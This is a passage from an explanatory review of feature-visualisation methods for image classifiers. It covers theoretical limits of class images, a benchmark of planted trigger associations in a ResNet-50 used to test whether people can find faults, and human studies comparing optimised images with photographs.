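But the altered image can also show things that were not in the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the scores of the classes it suppressed most, including "school bus". The picture changed considerably, and a viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had detected traces of a bus in the iguana. A viewer could also overlook a feature that is present, because a photograph that already shows it perfectly may hardly change. To reduce these mistakes, Hamblin and colleagues propose showing the changes only in regions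 that a separate method marks as important for the score.

In another check, they randomized the weights in more and more of the network's layers. As they did, the search's changes to the photograph stopped resembling the intended birds, and eventually the search stopped altering the photograph. The changes therefore depend on what the network has learned, which the similarity test alone cannot establish.

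Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation and that their penalty, like an image prior, can hide a spurious feature.

### What the highest and lowest scores leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could ever guarantee that a class image explains the network. They assumed an ideal search that returns the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images, along with their scores. Someone would then use these to predict the score of a new image.

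The difficulty already appears with two pixels, a and b, whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. Consider these two scores:

| Image (a, b) | 0.9a + 0.1b | 0.1a + 0.9b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both classifiers give the black image the same lowest score and the white image the same highest score, so the ideal search returns identical results for both. But one classifier responds almost entirely to the first pixel and the other to the second. The search results can't show whether the image (1, 0) scores 0.9 or 0.1.

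The same happens with any number of pixels. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, each limited to between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring image has a brightness of 1 at every pixel with a positive weight and 0 at every pixel with a negative weight. The image shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

For weighted sums, Geirhos and colleagues use a starker pair, a and 1 − b. Both are lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), but at (1, 1), a equals 1 and 1 − b equals 0. Their proof treats the weights as recoverable whenever the score is lowest at (0, 0). The table above is a counterexample, so the true result is slightly more negative than the one they state.

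Their main theorem covers much more general functions, but a single pixel x is enough to show the idea. Suppose one score stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. Another rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5, then stays there. Both have a lowest value of 0 at x = 0 and a highest value of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1. Any prediction for that point based only on these extremes will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the scores.

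A person who ignores the two images and always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores will be off by at most half the range. According to the theorem, for many kinds of function, no method that uses the images can guarantee a smaller error.

Geirhos and colleagues worked out which assumptions about the function would change this.

| What we know about the function | Can we predict its other values? | Can we tell whether a value is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
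|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
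| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee for the whole family, though some members may still be predictable. Convexity helps a little, because the theorem then rules out only guaranteeing an error below a quarter of the range, rather than below half.

The limit on the rate of change, L, is the most relevant to real classifiers. If a one-pixel score must rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and L is 1, the score must follow a straight line, so we know every value. If L is 2, both one-pixel scores described above are possible, and the value at x = 0.5 could be 0 or 1. Adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers' scores can change very quickly in some directions, so a small L is unrealistic for them. It is somewhat more realistic for robust classifiers.

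### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It does not show that class images usually mislead, and people can still predict a particular network's responses correctly. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so training could plausibly produce something like them, though how often it does is an open question.

The theorem also measures the error at the worst possible input, which might be static that no camera would produce. The error on photographs could be much smaller than the guarantee. But to expect that, we would need some reason to think that the network behaves simply on photographs, and the class image can't provide one.

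The theorem is also limited because it assumes a search for the plain maximum, while most researchers add a penalty. For a linear score, maximising w·x − λ‖x‖² gives w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights, as the first section showed. With λ = 0.5, the two scores in the two-pixel table give the images (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), even though their plain maximum is the same. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty can solve this problem in the linear case.

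The information is lost again, however, if the penalty is too weak. With λ = 0.05, the two solutions would be (9, 1) and (1, 9). If brightness can't exceed 1, both become the white image (1, 1).

For a deep network, the penalised image reveals less. At a peak within the brightness limits, the slope of the objective is zero, so

∇S_c(I) = 2λI

The penalised class image is therefore a scaled copy of the network's gradient at that image. Because a deep network's gradient changes from one image to the next, the class image describes the network's behaviour only near that one artificial image. This makes the low similarity in the early and middle layers a practical concern.

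If the theory matters in practice, units that behave more like weighted sums should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which they had results from an earlier experiment with people. For each unit, they started the search from photographs that activated it strongly and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start of the search tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36.

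The relationship weakened when they included later steps. A different measure, how far the search strayed from a straight path, had a correlation of only 0.02. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because the positive result depends on the measure and the number of steps.

Tagade and Rumbelow object that every way of evaluating a network lacks the same guarantees. Two classifiers can agree on a whole test set and still differ on the next photograph. Their objection is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorem to dismiss class images altogether. Geirhos and colleagues accept much the same point about the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, since a few high values do not determine the rest of a function. But a test set at least measures the network's behaviour on the kind of input people care about.

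### Exploring with class images and confirming with photographs

Geirhos and colleagues advise using such images to explore a network and form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Bladon and Bent similarly warn that their optimised images for the face area go beyond the natural range, so it is risky to infer from them what a brain region "really encodes".

Confirming that a class image explains how a network processes photographs is an even bigger problem when the person checking the network did not train it. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network's visualisations can change drastically while its behaviour on photographs barely changes, so they advise outside auditors not to rely on visualisations.

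They also recommend running the similarity test on every new method and looking at photographs alongside the optimised images. The photographs need to be chosen with some care. Zhou and colleagues point out that when high scores are rare, most photographs above a chosen cut-off are only just above it. Moving the cut-off slightly can then replace many of the examples and change what the feature seems to mean.

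Tagade and Rumbelow used their prototypes in roughly the recommended way. The ResNet-18 prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people. To test this, they collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet. The network was right for 72.5% of lighter-skinned people and 60% of darker-skinned people.

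This agrees with their prediction, but with so few photographs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. (The first figure also can't be exact, since 72.5% of 50 photographs is not a whole number.) They report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in the training photographs, which makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't show that the network's accuracy depends on skin colour.

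Tagade and Rumbelow made a second prediction by comparing two prototypes. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, showed a much weaker face than the one for "academic gown", so they expected the network to confuse the two classes when a photograph showed a mortarboard and a face but no gown.

| Photographs of mortarboards | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|
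| Without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| With a face | 70.5% | 0.25 |

This is stronger evidence because the gap is larger and the probability moved towards the class they had named in advance. As with the dumbbells, a better test would use edited versions of the same photographs.

Exploring this way can still miss things. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), the prototype method may need careful tuning to show a planted association when the network has learned many other features of the class. The predictions about gowns and mortarboards also did not depend on the similarity test. An image that failed the test could have suggested the same faces, and the same photographs would have tested the idea equally well.

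## Whether people can use these images to find a fault or predict a response

A class image can help people find a fault only if they notice the right thing in it. This is hard to check in a case like the dumbbells, because nobody can be sure what that network had learned. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by deliberately putting faults into a classifier and asking people to identify them from artificial images. People chose the right answer about three times as often as they would have by guessing when they saw one kind of class image, but did no better than guessing with another.

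### Twelve planted associations

Casper and colleagues planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault linked a known trigger to an unrelated class. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji somewhere in the photograph. Four were styles, which give the whole photograph the look of another picture, such as one of elephant skin. The other four were everyday objects already in the photograph.

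| Trigger | Kind | Label the classifier gives | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star, on a wallet | Patch | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry, on a red wolf | Patch | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans, on a piggy bank | Style | Ruler | 96.0% |
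| Wood grain, on a ladle | Style | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Object | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Object | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Object | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Object | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would show little sign of a problem.

The study compared nine ways of making images, seven of them from earlier work. For each association, every method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that did best on that method's own objective. Each method had its own group of 100 people, who looked at the ten images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw images from all nine methods.

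Two of the methods made ordinary class images by maximising the score of the target class, such as "cicada". One was the Fourier search of Olah and colleagues. The other adjusted a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, instead of adjusting the pixels themselves. This network is much like the formulas behind the fooling images.

Other methods design a patch that makes the classifier give the target label when the patch is pasted into photographs of other things. The simplest changes the patch's pixels directly. Two more use an image generator to make the patch, either by adjusting the generator's internal activations or by retraining it. A fourth, SNAFUE, starts from these artificial patches and searches for pieces of real photographs that produce similar activity inside the classifier.

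### What people found

The following table gives the average share of people who picked the right trigger.

| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class images, Fourier search | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Class images, position-to-colour network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patches, pixels changed directly | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Patches, generator's activations adjusted | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
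| Patches, generator retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The two kinds of class image came from the same classifier and maximised the same scores, so the scores can't explain why the Fourier search failed. The classifier contained the associations, but that search didn't produce images in which people could recognise them. Seeing nothing suspicious in a set of class images is therefore little reason to think the class is free of faults.

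People's success with the better class images varied widely by class. 97% identified the smiley emoji and 83% the fork, but only 4% identified the donut and 1% the strawberry. If 100 people were guessing at random, the chance that at most one would be right is about one in 40,000, so something must have drawn people towards the wrong options. The images may have misled them, but few people might have picked the strawberry whatever they saw, and the study had no group without images to rule this out.

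Different methods failed on different associations. With the retrained generator, 100% of people identified the sandwich, compared with 25% for the better class images, but only 1% identified the fork. This is a good reason to use several methods, although the group that saw all of them did only two percentage points better than the group that saw the best single method, a difference within the margin of error.

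Class images did at least as well as images of hidden units. Casper and colleagues made images for the ten units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to each target class. With the position-to-colour network, 24% of people chose correctly using the unit images, compared with 37% using the class images. With the Fourier search, 12% chose correctly using either kind. The researchers suggest that a classifier usually detects a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, and that images of single units add distracting content.

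On average, every method failed to reveal the planted styles, although the styles almost always changed the classifier's answer. The planted objects changed it less than half the time, yet people found them much more easily. The strength of an association's effect on how photographs are classified is evidently a poor guide to how visible it will be in these images. One possible reason is that optimised images tend to have odd textures anyway, so a viewer can't tell a planted texture from a by-product of the search.

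Casper and colleagues also tested CLIP in place of people, using the same eight options. It did worse than people, and its ranking of the methods was close to the reverse of theirs. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was highest for the Fourier class images, at 21%, and lowest for the patches that had helped people most, at 6%. A ranking by CLIP therefore can't replace a trial with people for finding faults. Görgün and colleagues' comparison of class images also relied partly on CLIP, but the task was easier because CLIP only had to name the class, and volunteers preferred the same method.

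### How ordinary features hide a planted one

The same classifier was then used in an open competition, which ended in March 2024. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries. In the first part, entrants had to beat 49% on the multiple-choice survey, using ten images or captions for each association. Yun and others set a new record with an improved version of the retrained generator, according to the organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. The prototypes of Tagade and Rumbelow, the only class images among the four entries, came last.

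The second part used four more associations, whose triggers were everyday objects that the organisers kept secret. Entrants knew the target class but had no list of options. Two methods are new here. FEUD turns an optimised patch into a more realistic picture, and TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures.

| Target class | Secret trigger | Prototypes | Improved generator | TextCAVs | FEUD | SNAFUE |
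|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | Carrot | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Barrel |
| Coho salmon | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | Christmas tree | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Boxing gloves |

The prototypes led to three correct guesses out of four, and the fourth was fairly close, a much better result than their last place in the survey. The secret triggers included no styles or patches, and Tagade and Rumbelow were interpreting images from a method they had designed themselves, which probably made the task easier. Four associations are also too few to rank the methods.

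Some of the wrong guesses are informative. Boxing gloves are used with punching bags, and a barrel looks rather like a drum. In these cases, the method may have found something the classifier learned from real photographs of the class, which then hid the planted object.

Tagade and Rumbelow had seen this problem in their own images. When they maximised the class score, the strong features that the classifier had learned from ordinary training tended to obscure subtler ones, such as the planted triggers. A simple example shows why. Suppose the score for "cicada" is

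S = 10 × wings + 2 × fork

and the classifier labels a photograph "cicada" whenever S is above 1.5. A fork at full strength scores 2, so it's enough to cause a mistake. Now limit the class image by requiring that the squares of the two amounts add up to 1. The best image has 0.98 of wings and 0.20 of fork, with a score of 10.2. An image with wings alone scores 10.0, only 2% less. The search gains almost nothing by drawing the fork, and a viewer could easily overlook the faint one that it does draw.

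The same thing can happen when nothing has been planted, so maximising one part of the class score at a time helped Neuhaus and colleagues.

Tagade and Rumbelow replaced the class score with a cosine similarity. This probably helps because an image can't score higher just by making a strong response stronger. They also rewarded differences between images for the same class, so that the set would cover more of the class's features. The ordinary features still dominated many of the results.

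Other entrants tackled the masking more directly. FEUD and the improved generator both penalised patches that resembled the target class. TextCAVs avoids drawing anything. It translates CLIP's embedding of a word, such as "carrot", into a direction v in the classifier's internal activity h, and computes

sensitivity = ∇S_c(h) · v

The classifier's sensitivity to a word is the rate at which the class score rises as the activity moves in that word's direction. The method subtracts the sensitivity of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and lists the words with the largest difference. For "drum", the sensitivities to words that both classifiers associate with drums largely cancel out, which leaves "carrot" near the top.

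The only two entries that found all four triggers, including the improved generator, both used an unaltered classifier for comparison. Someone checking a new classifier will often have no such copy. Even if they do, the comparison can only show how the two classifiers differ. Several ordinary classifiers confused bird feeders with hummingbirds, so comparing two of them might well hide the fault the person is looking for. The prototypes needed no second classifier, so their three correct guesses are more relevant to ordinary use than their ranking suggests.

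By the end of the competition, at least one method had helped people find each patch and object trigger. Style triggers were still hard to find. Casper and colleagues think current methods may be unable to show them clearly, or they may be too difficult for people to recognise and name.

### Predicting which picture a unit responds to

People more often want to predict how a network will respond to an ordinary photograph than to find a hidden fault. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that optimised images were less useful for this than a very simple alternative, photographs that strongly activate the same unit.

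The units were pattern detectors inside Inception-V1. Each was applied at every position in the picture, and its responses were averaged across positions. For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. The example images came either from the Fourier search or from the ImageNet validation photographs, and a control condition had no example images.

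Ten people familiar with such networks took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

A second experiment with 23 people gave a larger gap, with 72% accuracy for optimised images and 91% for photographs. The 13 participants without special knowledge did about as well as the ten experts. Many publications show just one optimised image for each unit, but with a single example, accuracy fell to about 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Units that Borowski and colleagues picked because their images looked especially clear were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

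These figures are close to the best that can be expected, because one test photograph was among those that activated the unit most strongly and the other was among those that activated it least. Most pairs of photographs would be much more alike.

Photographs also have an advantage in this task because the test pictures are photographs too. If a unit responds to dogs' ears, the photographs that activate it most will probably all show dogs, and so will the correct answer. A person can match one dog to another without realising that the ears matter. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mostly needed for natural pictures. That's a fair reply if the aim is only to predict responses, but the 92% is still weak evidence that people understood what caused those responses.

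### Predicting the effect of covering something up

This distinction matters because Olah and colleagues had recommended optimisation as a way to separate causes from things that merely accompany them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced a task designed so that matching pictures of dogs to other pictures of dogs would not be enough.

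Researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain-coloured square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's response as much as possible and the other where it reduced the response as little as possible. People had to say which copy would activate the unit more. If the unit responds to a dog's ears, for example, covering the ears should reduce its response more than covering the legs.

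The researchers recruited 323 people online. They excluded those who failed checks on attention and effort, then analysed responses from 50 people for each kind of example image. The two lead researchers also did the task.

| Example images | Online participants | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the important part | 66% | 70% |
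| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of example helped a little, and none was significantly better than the others. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and 67% to knowing 34%. The difference is 14 percentage points, so the optimised images supplied the answer to roughly one question in seven.

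People could achieve most of their accuracy without seeing any examples, because the part of a photograph that a unit responds to is often the part that stands out to a person. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been correct 63% of the time. The lead researchers' own scores make it unlikely that online participants did poorly because they were careless or misunderstood the task.

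One limit of the experiment is that a square of fixed size can cover more than the feature in question or only part of it. Some questions were also harder because the two squares had similar effects, and accuracy tended to rise when the effects differed more. But these problems applied equally to all the example images, so if optimised images isolated causes much better than photographs do, some advantage should have appeared.

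Later experiments with people found that the individual units of larger vision models were no easier to interpret, so bigger networks are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. The same kind of prediction task has become a common way to test new methods. *Sparks of Explainability* describes its use to test MACO, and the 2025 study by Görgün and colleagues used it to test VITAL.

### Which of these results apply to class images

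Both Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues tested hidden units, so applying their results to class images is an inference. The results may overstate how much class images help, because people need examples to know what an unnamed hidden unit responds to, whereas a class already has a label. Anyone who reads "ostrich" can already guess that covering the bird will lower the score more than covering the grass, so a class image has less to add.

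People can't guess an association from the label if it makes no sense to them, such as a smiley emoji with "bullfrog". The survey of planted associations tested for such associations using class scores, so it's the more relevant evidence for someone who wants to use class images to look for faults.

Photographs can also be useless here, because if nobody has a photograph of a bullfrog with a smiley emoji on it, the highest-scoring photographs for "bullfrog" will just show bullfrogs. Class images led 97% of people to the emoji without any such photograph. Casper and colleagues' main argument for synthesising images is that methods that analyse existing photographs can only reveal features those photographs contain.

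Even the right photographs aren't always enough. The researchers tested 16 methods for marking the important regions of a picture on photographs that contained a planted patch. Most of the methods struggled to locate the patch better than a program that only marks edges. Only one, which covers parts of the picture and measures the effect on the score, consistently did better.

The argument is weaker for everyday objects. Forks appear in ordinary photographs, and the classifier labelled 30.8% of the photographs with forks "cicada". Someone looking through all the photographs it labelled "cicada" might have noticed the forks fairly quickly. The survey had no group that tried this, so the high scores for objects don't show that anyone needed synthesised images to find them. The patches are a better test, and the better class images helped most people with three of the four patches.

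Real faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. Classifiers tend to learn planted associations especially strongly, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. People in the survey also chose from eight options that included the right answer, and they saw only images for a class known to be faulty. Someone checking an unfamiliar ImageNet classifier would have 1,000 classes to go through and no list of possible faults. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* accordingly describes the benchmark as a basic sanity check.

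SNAFUE uses synthesis to find a direction and photographs to provide concrete examples of it. Casper and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 with no planted faults, using 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. For each pair, they pasted ten pieces of real photographs into pictures of the first class and checked whether the network switched to the second. Of the 50,000 pieces, 6.9% caused the intended mistake at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from photographs of the second class itself.

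Many of the successful pieces were easy to describe. Pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. The researchers think the effect of the children reflects a bias in the training photographs, which is plausible because children ride tricycles. An artificial patch might also have looked like a child, but it could have fooled the network through a pattern that people can't see. A hidden pattern is a less likely explanation for a piece of an ordinary photograph, because nobody has optimised it.
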